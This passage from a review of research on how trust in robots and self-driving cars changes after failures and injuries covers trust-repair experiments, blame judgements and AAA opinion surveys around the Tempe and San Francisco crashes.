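Neither pattern fits the simple Beta model of trust, in which the order of events does not affect the final level. Both could still be true, because an early error may shape people's first impression of a robot, while a late one is fresh in their minds when a researcher asks about it. If so, the measured loss of trust would be greatest just after an injury, whenever it happened, and would last longest if people had little earlier experience of the machine. None of these studies measured trust often enough over a long enough period to test this.

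### People who carry on regardless

In some experiments, a robot's failure hardly changed what people did. In the best known, published by Robinette and co-workers in 2016, a robot first guided each participant to a room, and for half of them it did so badly. The experimenters then staged an emergency with artificial smoke and an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had seen it fail a few minutes earlier. In small follow-up tests, the robot directed people towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most still did not leave by the way they had come in.

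In a 2015 experiment by Salem and co-workers, set in a home, people carried out most of an erratic robot's requests, including throwing away somebody's unopened post and pouring orange juice on a plant. People who had seen the robot behave erratically obeyed about as often as those who had seen it work properly. Whether they could undo the result affected their choices more.

Rossi and colleagues describe a third case, in which mechanical faults in a child-sized humanoid robot called iCub did not reduce participants' trust in it. The robot recovered without help and gave people some information about the faults, although giving this information made the interaction seem worse to them.

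The betting experiment suggests that failures affect what people do with a robot, not only what they say about it, because people who saw a fumble moved real money away from the robot. But they had an obvious alternative in the coin, and they had time to think. People in the smoky corridor had to decide quickly, and a robot that seemed to be there to help may have looked like better evidence than their own memory of the building.

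The evacuation therefore shows that people may rely on a robot after it has failed, at least under pressure. It doesn't show that they would do so after an injury. The robot's earlier failure had only wasted their time, and nobody had told them that it had led someone into a fire. That failure also had little bearing on whether the robot knew the emergency exits.

Because of overtrust like this, people may not keep out of a faulty machine's way even when a survey shows they have little trust in it.

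### Apologies, denials and the reason for a failure

Much of the research on what a robot, or the company behind it, should say after the robot fails starts from an experiment about human accountants by Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks (2004). *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) describes the experiment. Participants played hiring managers and watched videotaped interviews with a job candidate who had allegedly filed a client's taxes incorrectly. The allegation was either that the candidate didn't know the tax code (a failure of competence) or had misfiled on purpose (a failure of integrity). The candidate then either apologised or denied the allegation.

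Participants trusted the candidate more after an apology if the issue was competence, and more after a denial if it was integrity. The usual explanation is that people weigh evidence about the two differently. A mathematician who solves a hard problem is clearly good at mathematics, and a slip in addition won't change anybody's mind. But one occasion of cheating can outweigh many honest exams, because honest people rarely cheat. Someone who admits to incompetence can still promise to improve, while someone who admits to a dishonest act confirms strong evidence that they are dishonest.

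Sebo and colleagues tested whether this applies to robots. They had 82 people, mostly of student age, play a shooting game on tablets against a small humanoid robot. Players scored points by hitting asteroids, and sometimes received a power-up that could either blast all the asteroids on the screen or immobilise the opponent for 15 seconds. Before the third round, the robot promised not to immobilise the participant, but it did so during that round.

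The experimenters programmed the robot either to exclaim that it had hit the wrong button, which made the broken promise look like incompetence, or to celebrate, which made the breach look deliberate. After the round, the robot either apologised or denied having pressed the button. In the next round, the participant received a power-up and could retaliate.

| How the robot behaved | Participants who immobilised it at the first chance |
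|---|---|
| "Wrong button", then apology | 14% |
| "Wrong button", then denial | 29% |
| Celebration, then apology | 30% |
| Celebration, then denial | 60% |

Retaliating by immobilising the robot earned participants about 58 points on average, while blasting the asteroids earned about 90. The anger seems to have passed quickly, because how the robot had framed its action made no clear difference to how participants used their second and third power-ups.

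The trust ratings from the questionnaire after the game differed slightly from the retaliation results. On a scale from 1 to 7, the robot that blamed the wrong button scored 3.54 if it apologised and 2.73 if it denied blame. After the celebration, the denial scored slightly higher than the apology. Both differences were in the same direction as in the accountant study, but the second was not statistically significant. Denying a deliberate violation therefore provoked the most retaliation but did not produce the lowest trust ratings. Sebo and colleagues suggest that retaliation was an immediate, visceral response and that the ratings came from calmer reflection.

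The conflict with the accountant study may come partly from what people could check. The hiring managers had only an allegation and a denial, and couldn't tell which was true, whereas the people playing against the robot had seen it immobilise them and heard it celebrate. The accountant study also found that people trust someone less after evidence exposes their denial as a lie than after an apology. Vehicles and factories often have cameras, so a company that denies responsibility for an injury risks having footage disprove the denial.

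Sebo and colleagues also warn against presenting a deliberate act as a mistake. This form of deception is more tempting because participants in their experiment retaliated less when the robot said it had pressed the wrong button.

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that came closer to the kind of decision that might injure somebody. In it, 44 students carried out two simulated military patrols behind a guide that could detect explosives. The guide was a virtual soldier for half of the students and a virtual four-legged robot for the other half. On each patrol, an explosion designed to startle the students went off a few metres ahead but did no harm.

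After the explosion on one patrol, the guide admitted that it had advised the participant badly because its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. On the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. In both explanations, it acknowledged that the participant had been in danger. The student participants rated the guide's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 before the explosion, after it, and after the explanation.

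| Explanation | Rating | Before | After explosion | After explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The explosion lowered the guide's ratings for ability more than those for benevolence or integrity. When the guide blamed an error, its benevolence and integrity ratings returned almost to where they had started, and its ability rating partly recovered. When it said it had chosen to take the risk, its ability rating rose somewhat, its integrity rating hardly changed, and its benevolence rating fell further. Students also liked the guide less when it said it had chosen the risk than when it blamed an error, although they thought it equally intelligent in both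 cases.

Students' trust in the guide's ability recovered after they heard that its sensor was permanently weak. This is hard to defend as calibration, because the guide will presumably miss the next explosive too. One reason may be that some students treated the sensor as separate from the guide, even when the guide was a robot and the sensor was part of it. The admission of fault may also have worked as an apology. Their reaction to the choice makes more sense, because they had learned that the guide would put speed before their safety.

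Kox and colleagues didn't include a patrol with no explanation, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway as the students walked on unharmed. But walking on unharmed can't explain why benevolence recovered after one explanation and fell after the other.

Both explanations may be true of the same injury. Suppose a robotaxi clips a cyclist while overtaking. Its sensors may have misjudged the gap, and its developers may also have set it to accept narrow gaps so that passengers aren't late. If the public reacts as the students did, the company would keep more trust by talking only about the sensors. Kox and colleagues note that a machine's choices reflect its developers' priorities, so the public may most need to hear about those priorities, even though that explanation loses more trust.

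The students judged the soldier and the robot similarly. This conflicts with a report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, AFRL (2021), which found that robots lost more perceived trustworthiness than human partners after a violation. That difference appeared only when people could attribute the violation to a specific cause, and failures of ability had much stronger effects than failures of benevolence or integrity. Kox and colleagues may have been unable to detect a difference because each group had 22 students and both guides were computer characters.

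### When the robot fails again

A robot's apology is less convincing the third time. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan have used a simulated warehouse in several experiments on repeated failures. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (2023) describes the task. A robot picks out ten boxes, one at a time, and the participant checks each serial number against a monitor. The third, sixth and ninth boxes are wrong. Participants lose a point if they approve a wrong box, and those with the most points earn a $5 bonus.

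Each time the robot picked a wrong box, it apologised, promised to do better, claimed to have picked the correct one or, in the control condition, stayed silent. The 400 participants differed in how far they thought the robot could have feelings and intentions, and these beliefs affected how well apologies and denials worked. An apology is supposed to express regret, so it presumably does little for someone who thinks a robot can't regret anything.

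In *Three Strikes and you are out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises over repeated violations. The study had 240 participants and three violations, according to *Robot* (2023), a University of Michigan School of Information news item. None of the four strategies fully restored the robot's trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises restored its rating for benevolence but not for ability or integrity, and denials did worst throughout.

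People thus came to accept that the robot meant well but still doubted that it could do the job. Their doubt seems reasonable, since the robot kept making mistakes. If it was like the robot in the other warehouse experiments, it was wrong three times out of ten, and apologizing would not have made it more accurate.

The experiment can't show that there is a limit beyond which trust can't recover, because participants never saw the robot work well for a long time after its failures. Robert nevertheless presented the result as support for the "three strikes" saying in the title, which suggests such a limit. In the betting experiment, two successes were enough to restore most people's confidence after a single failure. Both results fit the idea that people respond mainly to performance and only a little to words.

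*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured each participant's trust before the robot did anything, after a success, after a scripted failure, after an apology and after a short period of reflection. Success raised trust quickly, and failure lowered it sharply. The apology made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable. Pessimistic participants cared more about seeing the robot correct its error than about hearing it express regret. People became less willing to give the robot more work after as few as two errors.

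Studies of particular strategies for repairing trust conflict so much that relying on any one of them would be unwise. In *Having the Right Attitude* (2022), Esterwood and Robert reviewed earlier experiments and counted three in which apologies repaired trust, three in which they made no difference and one in which they did harm. Explanations helped in one experiment, failed in three and had mixed results in another.

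Results for denials are just as mixed. Denials did worst in the three-violation study, and *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) reports that they caused more discomfort than apologies or compensation, whether the robot had lacked competence or integrity. But in a game described in *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), denying a mistake did repair trust, as did justifying it and promising to improve. The results may differ partly because some lies are more obvious than others. In the warehouse, participants could see that the robot had brought the wrong box just by looking at the monitor.

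Studies also disagree about whether a robot should blame itself. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's instructions and then gave a reason. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed outside circumstances and least when it admitted a failure of integrity. Yet *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which a robot did better by apologising and accepting the blame than by denying it, and in which a denial was sometimes worse than silence. According to the same review, trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks a promise to improve than when it fails again after a simpler attempt at repair.

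A meta-analysis can average out some of these conflicts. In 2025 Esterwood and Robert combined 22 experiments, with 3,763 participants, that compared trying to repair trust with not trying. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was small. Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful", as Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*.

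It is partly good for safety that apologies don't completely restore trust. A robot that apologises is as likely to fail as before, unless somebody has also fixed it. If apologies restored trust completely, companies could use them to keep people close to dangerous machines.

Compensation gives the injured person more than words. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) reports an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly violated people's trust during a shared task. Compensation was the most effective repair, raising trust and willingness to work with the robot again and reducing discomfort. However, a mistake in an online task is much easier to make up for than a lost finger.

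### From a wrong box to a broken wrist

The worst outcomes in these experiments were a few lost dollars or points, a virtual shelf on the floor and a virtual explosion that hurt nobody. Predicting the effect of a real injury from these results requires several assumptions that the experiments can't test.

One assumption concerns how trust falls as harm increases. Glawe and colleagues compared two levels of severity and found that the worse failure reduced trust more, but two levels are too few to establish the shape of the curve. Trust might level off, because people who already expect a machine to fail have little trust left to lose. It might also collapse once someone is injured. The experiment did not test this, since a broken gripper and a toppled shelf both leave the participant unharmed.

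Some evidence suggests that words repair trust less well as the harm grows. Sebo and colleagues mention an experiment in which a robot regained trust by justifying its failure when the consequences were less severe. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, have designed an online experiment that simulates minor and serious errors in a warehouse and tests each style of apology after both. They expect a humorous apology to do better than a plain one after a minor error, and to lose that advantage or backfire after a serious one.

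The robots in these studies also failed often, with three wrong boxes out of ten or four failed tasks out of six. Participants could learn within minutes that such a robot was unreliable, and they were right to trust it less. A real injury might be the first serious failure in millions of miles. The laboratory results would then apply only if people react to the event itself and pay little attention to how rare it is.

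The recovery of trust may also be harder to extrapolate from these experiments than the initial loss. The people who bet on the robot arm saw it put the bottle in the bin twice after it had failed, so they knew that it now worked. A pedestrian knocked down by a robotaxi gets no such reassurance if she avoids robotaxis afterwards. She may also be afraid of the car even though she accepts that it is safer than a human driver, and a bet on whether it will stop would not measure that fear.

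These experiments also relied on young participants, whose average age was 26 in Glawe and colleagues' study, 23 in Kox and colleagues' and 21 in Sebo and colleagues'. In the facial-expression study, people aged 18 to 24 reacted strongly to both success and failure and soon lost the trust that an apology had restored, whereas those aged 25 to 30 kept it for longer. If this pattern holds more widely, experiments on students could exaggerate how quickly people gain and lose trust. Only three participants in the virtual-warehouse study worked in manufacturing, and none had to work with the same cobot again the next day to earn a living.

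Researchers could narrow the gap without hurting anyone. They could survey workers at factories with robots about their trust every few months, so that if an accident happened, they would already know how much the victim's colleagues had trusted the robots. They could then compare those colleagues with workers at similar sites that had no accident, recording both how the workers rated the robot and whether they kept working near it. The study would need many sites and would have to wait for an injury, but it would measure the loss of trust that researchers can only guess at from laboratory experiments.

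## Judgement experiments: whom people blame when a machine hurts someone

In a judgement experiment, researchers describe an injury and ask people to judge it, since they can't injure volunteers. They randomly assign some participants to read that a human driver hit a pedestrian, and others to read the same story with a self-driving car in the driver's place. If one group judges more harshly, the reason must be the change of driver, along with whatever readers assume about it.

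Readers' assumptions complicate the results. The word "self-driving" may make a reader think of sensors that work in the dark or of a rich company that can pay damages, even if the story mentions neither.

### The same crash with a different driver

When experimenters replace a lone human driver with a lone machine, people usually blame the machine more, though often not by much. Peng Liu and colleagues reported in 2019 that people reacted more harshly to crashes by self-driving cars than to identical crashes by human drivers. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) gave 198 people six stories in which a driver's mistake led to a crash, and also varied how hard the driving was. People blamed the machine more than the human for the same mistakes, and blamed both less when the situation was complex.

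In a second study, 317 people each read five stories. Some described novel situations, such as having to cross the centre line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle. Blame averaged about 73 points out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. The machine again received more blame than the human overall, although the result for simple situations was inconclusive. Franklin and colleagues concede that the gap may look small, but expect news coverage and social influence to widen it.

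The gap may also depend on how much people know about the crash. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, asked 2,647 people to investigate a collision at a busy intersection that injured the driver of another car. After a deliberately vague first description, participants gave a self-driving car 64.0 points of blame out of 100 and a human taxi driver 59.8. They then learned whether the driver, human or machine, had wanted the crash, caused it intentionally, foreseen it, been able to prevent it and tried to prevent it. Average blame rose to 72.9, and the difference between car and human disappeared.

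If this result holds for real crashes, people would judge a robotaxi most unfairly in the first hours, before investigators release any details. But participants may not have taken every detail of the experiment seriously. Some were told that a car had wanted to crash, and participants blamed drivers who couldn't have prevented the collision slightly more than drivers who could have.

Legal training doesn't seem to remove the bias. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022), 967 American trial judges assessed an accident involving a company's taxi. They assigned more liability when the taxi drove itself. They also rated identical injuries as more serious, which is harder to defend because who or what was driving doesn't change how bad an injury is. In a summary on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Rachlinski and Wistrich compare this to how people would rather get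 skin cancer from the sun than from a tanning bed.

### When the driver and the car both fail

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and their co-workers (2020) used stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first and could override it. Either driver could be a human or a machine.

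In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second swerved into the pedestrian. People blamed the second driver more, by about 64 points out of 100 in the first study, and it made no reliable difference whether that driver was a human or a machine. In other stories, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second did nothing, so both were at fault. The table shows how much more people blamed a human than a machine in those cases. The figures for the first three studies also include ratings of how far each driver had caused the death.

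| Study | Participants | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1. All pairings of human and machine drivers | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. One human and one machine | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. Choice between hitting five people and hitting one | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Story presented as a newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Newspaper article, representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The human received more blame every time, but by only 2.6 points in the largest and most representative sample. A gap that small weakly supports the warning by Awad and colleagues that juries may be too lenient with manufacturers after such crashes, and that regulators may have to set the safety standards instead.

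Edmond Awad worked on both this paper and the one that found more blame for machines. The results are compatible because the two papers made different comparisons. Franklin and colleagues compared two separate crashes, each with a lone driver. Awad and colleagues asked people to judge a human and a machine that had failed together in the same car. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, points out that whether the human or the machine gets more blame depends on the comparison.

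In Awad's second study, people blamed the machine less when there was a human in the car. A machine driving alone received 75.6 points of blame. It received 59.5 when a human was supposed to be monitoring it, and 48.5 when the human was driving and the machine was the backup. These results suggest that people will blame a robotaxi that hits somebody more than they would blame a taxi driver who did the same, and will blame a driver-assistance system less than the person at the wheel.

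The person operating a machine may get more blame than is fair. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), readers mainly blamed the driver even when they accepted that the driver had become less able to step in, for instance because of mind-wandering, which long stretches of automated driving make more likely. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls the human operator in such cases a "moral crumple zone", because the person nearest the machine takes blame that belongs elsewhere.

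Liu and Du found in 2021 that people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the human after crashes in partly automated cars, as the Society for Risk Analysis reports in *People Blame a Vehicle’s Automated System More Than Its Driver*. This conflicts with the results of Awad and colleagues, who studied the same kind of car. The difference may come from how the stories described each party's mistake, since Awad's participants also blamed the machine more when it alone had erred.

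When harm is unavoidable, people's judgement of what an autonomous car may do can depend on which human driver they compare it with. In *Blame It on the Self-Driving Car* (2020), people found harm to a pedestrian more permissible when an autonomous car caused it than when they imagined themselves driving. In *Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023), people judged another human driver's choice more permissible than a machine's. But the stories in these experiments involved deliberate choices between victims, and few real injuries happen that way.

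### Companies, passengers and victims

The difference in blame between car and driver is much smaller than the difference between the organisations behind them. In the intersection study, participants gave the taxi company 68.4 points of blame when the car drove itself and 34.8 when the company employed a human driver. Participants rated each party separately, so they could blame the company heavily without blaming the car less.

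*Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* (2020) reports similar results from 396 people, who rated how much five parties were to blame after a car hit a pedestrian. If the car was fully autonomous, they put little blame on its user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government. A more severe crash increased blame only for the government. In the laboratory experiments with robots, severity reduced trust, so blame and trust may respond to it differently. In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found that blame also moved to other parties when robot soldiers replaced human ones.

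People hold the occupant of a driverless car more responsible for a crash than the passenger of an ordinary taxi, though neither is driving, according to *Not in Control, but Liable?* (2024), which covers seven experiments with 2,668 participants. The victim also received more blame in the intersection study, with 26.3 points when a self-driving car was involved and 20.9 when a human was driving the taxi.

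How the authorities divide the blame for a crash can affect whether people want to buy automated cars. Paschalidis, Zhai and Guo (2023), in *The Twofold Role of Legal Liability Misattribution on Intention to Buy*, surveyed 1,524 people in China about an invented crash modelled on one in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. A distracted driver and a malfunctioning system were both at fault. Respondents who thought the authorities in the story had put too much liability on the driver were less willing to buy an automated car, partly because they trusted such cars less. Thinking that the authorities had put too little on the driver had no significant effect. A manufacturer may therefore lose sales if it persuades a court to blame the driver.

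### The imagined perfect machine

One proposal is that people blame a machine more than a person for the same mistake because they compare what it did with what a perfect machine would have done. When a human driver brakes a second too late, readers recognise an ordinary lapse, but when a car does so, they can easily imagine one that never looks away and brakes at once.

Comparing a self-driving car with a perfect one could count against it even when it did nothing wrong. Suppose a drunk driver runs a red light and hits a robotaxi. A perfect robotaxi might have seen him coming and stopped before the junction. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, argue that courts may hold manufacturers liable for crashes their cars did not cause, on the ground that the cars could have avoided more than a human driver could. Julian De Freitas and co-workers found similar reasoning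 among ordinary people, who held the maker of a self-driving car more liable even when the car was not at fault and were more inclined to think about how it might have avoided the crash.

People evidently imagine the machine doing better, but it is less clear that they imagine it doing everything perfectly. Franklin and colleagues asked participants how much they had expected a mistake, and the average was higher for machines (5.35) than for humans (5.02). Participants therefore can't have blamed machines more because they thought machines were better drivers, although they answered after reading five stories about crashes, which may have lowered their opinion of machines.

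People might still hold machines to a standard that they don't expect machines to meet. Participants who trusted automated vehicles more also blamed them more, which fits this idea, but trust explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in blame.

*Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2023) suggests that people do not always hold machines to a higher standard than humans. It compared human and machine drivers in six traffic scenarios. In five, people blamed the machine more and trusted it less. In the sixth, a car passed a stopped bus and hit pedestrians who were crossing in front of the bus, and people blamed the human driver much more. A human driver should anticipate that people may step out from behind a bus, but participants apparently did not expect a machine to. A follow-up experiment confirmed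 that the reversal depended on how much more foreseeable the incident was for a human than for a machine.

If readers were comparing every car with a perfect machine, they should have blamed the car here too, because a perfect machine would have slowed down for the bus. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people apply stereotypes about what machines and humans can each do, and that these stereotypes may be wrong. Companies can influence them. If advertisements persuaded the public that a robotaxi can predict where pedestrians will step out, people might well blame it more the next time it failed to.

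The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, expects people who see a headline about a crash to ask whether they would have avoided it themselves, and to answer without needing any proof. A fleet could have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still fail this test repeatedly, if almost anybody would have avoided the crashes it did have. The test is a poor guide to overall safety, but it has some merit, because a car that misses something obvious may have a fault that will show up elsewhere.

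### How safe people want the cars to be

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 4,566 people in three studies how safe a self-driving car must be before they would ride in it. In the first study, only 11 per cent of respondents would ride in one that had 10 per cent fewer accidents than the average driver.

The median respondent also believed that 66 per cent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as he or she did. That scale did not let people rate themselves as worse than average, so in the second study they ranked themselves among American drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 per cent of them. In both studies, people who rated themselves higher demanded more safety from the car.

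An obvious remedy is to tell people that most drivers overrate themselves. Shariff and colleagues tried this on half of the 1,925 people in their third study. These participants' average rating of their own driving fell from the 73rd percentile to the 61st, and they became less demanding about human taxi drivers. Their demands on self-driving cars did not change significantly. Across both halves of the study, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 per cent of drivers and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68 per cent.

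Vanity therefore doesn't explain why people demand more of the car than of another driver. Shariff and colleagues attribute the difference to algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst and colleagues found in their forecasting experiments.

Part of the demand is sensible, because the average accident rate includes drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers, and a careful person could be worse off in a car that only slightly improves on it. Wanting a car to be safer than 79 per cent of drivers is also far short of demanding perfection. The 11-point gap between the car and the taxi driver is harder to justify if safety is all that passengers care about.

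Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that allowing self-driving cars on the road once they are 10 per cent safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. The cars can save those lives only if people are willing to ride in them.

Promising more safety might not persuade people. Shariff and colleagues point to research on betrayal aversion, people's particular dislike of being harmed by something meant to protect them. In one experiment by Koehler and Gershoff, people awarded larger punitive damages for a fire started by a smoke alarm than for one started by a refrigerator. In another, they chose a vaccine with a 2 per cent chance of failing over one with a 1 per cent chance of failing and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm itself. If cars are like smoke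 alarms, a company that advertises its cars as lifesavers will face more anger when one of them kills somebody. Neither experiment involved cars, however, and passengers may value a robotaxi mainly because they don't have to drive it, rather than because it is safer.

### From one machine to others

A crash could also damage trust in machines that had nothing to do with it. The most extensive evidence comes from the experiments on government welfare programmes, in which one AI system's failure made people trust other AI systems less. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) used real news articles in some of these experiments and also tested why the distrust spread.

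Like Manoli and colleagues, the researchers think that people see AI systems as an outgroup whose members are much alike. Participants rated how far an agent belonged to the same group as themselves, giving humans 5.34 out of 7 and algorithms 1.86. To support this explanation, the researchers measured how alike people thought algorithms were, and in a separate study drew attention to the differences among algorithms.

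The distrust could make people less inclined to apply for public services. It was also poorly founded, because government agencies buy their systems from different suppliers or build their own, and these systems probably have little in common.

Distrust may spread differently among physical machines than among software. It might spread less between a factory arm and a robotaxi, which people can see are different things, and more between two companies' robotaxis, which look and behave much alike. The best-known experiments, by Manoli and colleagues, don't settle this because they also used software, a chatbot assistant. A direct test would be easy to run. Participants could read that one company's robotaxi had injured a cyclist, then rate their trust in that company's other cars, a rival's robotaxis and a warehouse robot. Half of them should be told that the rival uses different software,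 to test whether they take this into account.

### Readers and victims

Everyone in these experiments was an onlooker, and the events were invented except where Longoni and colleagues used real news articles. Awad and colleagues note that research on invented situations has reached mixed conclusions. When people respond differently to invented and real situations, the differences are mostly in what they would do themselves, not in how they judge others. On that evidence, the blame ratings are more trustworthy than the safety demands, which are people's predictions about their own future choices. Someone who insists on a nearly perfect car in a survey may accept a less safe one in practice.

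News of real crashes also comes with photographs, grieving relatives and opinion columns. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) mentions an analysis of social media comments about crashes of automated vehicles. Like participants in experiments, the commenters blamed the driving systems and the human drivers, but they also blamed the publicity for the vehicles. An experiment that gives participants a fixed list of things to blame can easily omit publicity.

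The people closest to an injury differ even more from the participants. A cyclist knocked down by a robotaxi may never learn whether its sensors detected her, while participants read this in the description of the accident. A passenger in the robotaxi may feel guilty. In a factory, an injured worker's colleagues may have watched the same robot arm for years and know who postponed its maintenance, and they have to go back to work beside it.

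Whom people blame for an injury may be a poor guide to whether they trust the machine. A passenger may blame a robotaxi for a crash and still book another the next morning because it is cheaper than a taxi. A worker may blame an accident entirely on a colleague who left a safety gate open, yet refuse to go near the robot arm.

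## Surveys: public trust before and after well-known crashes

Surveys ask about real machines, and respondents may have seen a real crash on the news. When a pollster repeats a question every year, a crash sometimes falls between two rounds, and the change in the answers gives a rough estimate of its effect. The estimate is rough because other events that year may also affect the answers, and because pollsters change their methods.

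### Ten years of asking drivers the same thing

The best-known series comes from AAA, an American federation of motor clubs. Since 2016 it has asked US drivers whether they would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them or be afraid to ride in it. In the first round, three in four were afraid, according to Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016). The table shows most of the later rounds. Figures marked "about" are 100% minus the other two answers. The last column gives the published description of the vehicle, which may paraphrase the survey question.

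| Round | Afraid | Would trust | Unsure | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 78% | 19% | 4% | self-driving |
| December 2017 | 63% | – | – | driverless |
| April 2018 | 73% | 20% | 7% | fully self-driving |
| January 2019 | 71% | – | – | fully self-driving |
| January 2020 | about 60% | 12% | 28% | able to drive itself |
| 2022 | 55% | 15% | about 30% | – |
| January 2023 | 68% | – | – | fully self-driving |
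| 2024 | 66% | 9% | 25% | fully self-driving |
| January 2025 | 61% | 13% | about 26% | self-driving |

### The rise after Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. AAA interviewed drivers a few weeks later and found that fear of self-driving cars had risen by 10 percentage points since December (Korosec, 2018, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*). AAA's telephone surveys had about 1,000 respondents each and a margin of error of 3 or 4 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the rise. When AAA (2019) asked again ten months after the crash, 71 per cent of respondents were still afraid.

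Herzberg's death is the most likely cause, but not the only possible one. A man using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, died in a crash in California five days later, and AAA referred to "incidents" in the plural. If the question changed from a "driverless" to a "fully self-driving" vehicle, that could also have changed a few answers.

The December figure is also strange because fear had fallen by 15 points during 2017, more than it rose after Tempe, without any event as conspicuous as a fatal crash to explain it. Fortune (2018) reported AAA's estimate that 20 million more drivers would now trust a self-driving vehicle. By April the share who would trust one was 20 per cent, almost the same as the 19 per cent that AAA (2017) had found in January 2017. The crash may have wiped out a year of growing trust. Or the December survey may have caught the public in an unusually good mood,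 in which case fear would have gone back up somewhat without any crash.

The answers of millennials, then aged roughly 18 to 36, make the second possibility hard to dismiss. The share who were afraid fell from 73 per cent in January 2017 to 49 per cent in December, then rose to 64 per cent in April. Some of this must be noise, since each round included far fewer than 1,000 millennials, but it also looks as if they had no settled opinions. Korosec notes that their fear rose more than any other generation's after the crash. That larger rise fits the Beta model of trust, in which people who trust a machine more have more trust to lose. It fits less well with the research on nuclear power and modified food, where bad news had an especially strong effect on people who were already hostile.

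Much of the reluctance existed before Herzberg died. In May 2017, 56 per cent of American adults said they would not want to ride in a driverless car, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans had concerns about self-driving cars before fatal Arizona accident*.

### A recovery that may not have happened

In 2020 AAA switched from telephone interviews to a panel whose members mostly answer online, and it warned in *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) that the new results were not directly comparable with the old ones. The drop in the fear column to 55 per cent by 2022 therefore does not reliably show that the public had largely got over the Tempe crash.

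The other columns show why the warning matters. The share of drivers who were unsure was 7 per cent in April 2018 and 28 per cent in January 2020. People may feel pushed to give a definite answer on the phone, whereas on a screen they can choose "unsure". The share willing to trust the vehicle was also lower in 2020, at 12 per cent compared with 20. Fewer people said they were afraid, but fewer also said they would trust the car. These answers don't amount to a recovery of trust, and the series can't show whether one took place.

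### The rise of 2023 and the injury that came after it

Fear rose by 13 points between the 2022 round and January 2023, a bigger jump than the one after Tempe. The method hadn't changed this time, and the margin of error was 4.3 points, so the rise was probably real. The crash in which a robotaxi seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco didn't cause it, because that crash happened in October 2023, nine months after the interviews.

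Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, said that AAA had not expected such a large change. He pointed to high-profile crashes in which drivers had relied too much on existing technology, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. Those cars had driver assistance, while the survey asked about cars that drive themselves, but many people confuse the two. In the same survey, 22 per cent expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without any supervision, and nearly one in ten thought they could buy a car that would drive while they slept. For somebody who believes this, a crash on Autopilot is evidence about driverless cars. However, Brannon gave his explanation after seeing the result, and drivers had also crashed while relying on such systems in earlier years.

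The 2024 survey is a better test of the San Francisco injury's effect, and it found no rise in fear. Carey reports in *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future* that 66 per cent were afraid, 2 points fewer than the year before. If the 2024 sample was about as large as the others, the margin of error on that change is about 6 points. Fear could therefore have risen by up to 4 points after the injury without AAA detecting it, but another 10-point jump is unlikely.

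The difference from Tempe may be due to Herzberg having died, while the pedestrian in San Francisco survived. Herzberg's death was also the first of its kind, and by 2023 drivers who were going to fear robotaxis may already have feared them. Fear might also have fallen further that year if nobody had been hurt. One figure a year is too little data to tell which of these explanations is right.

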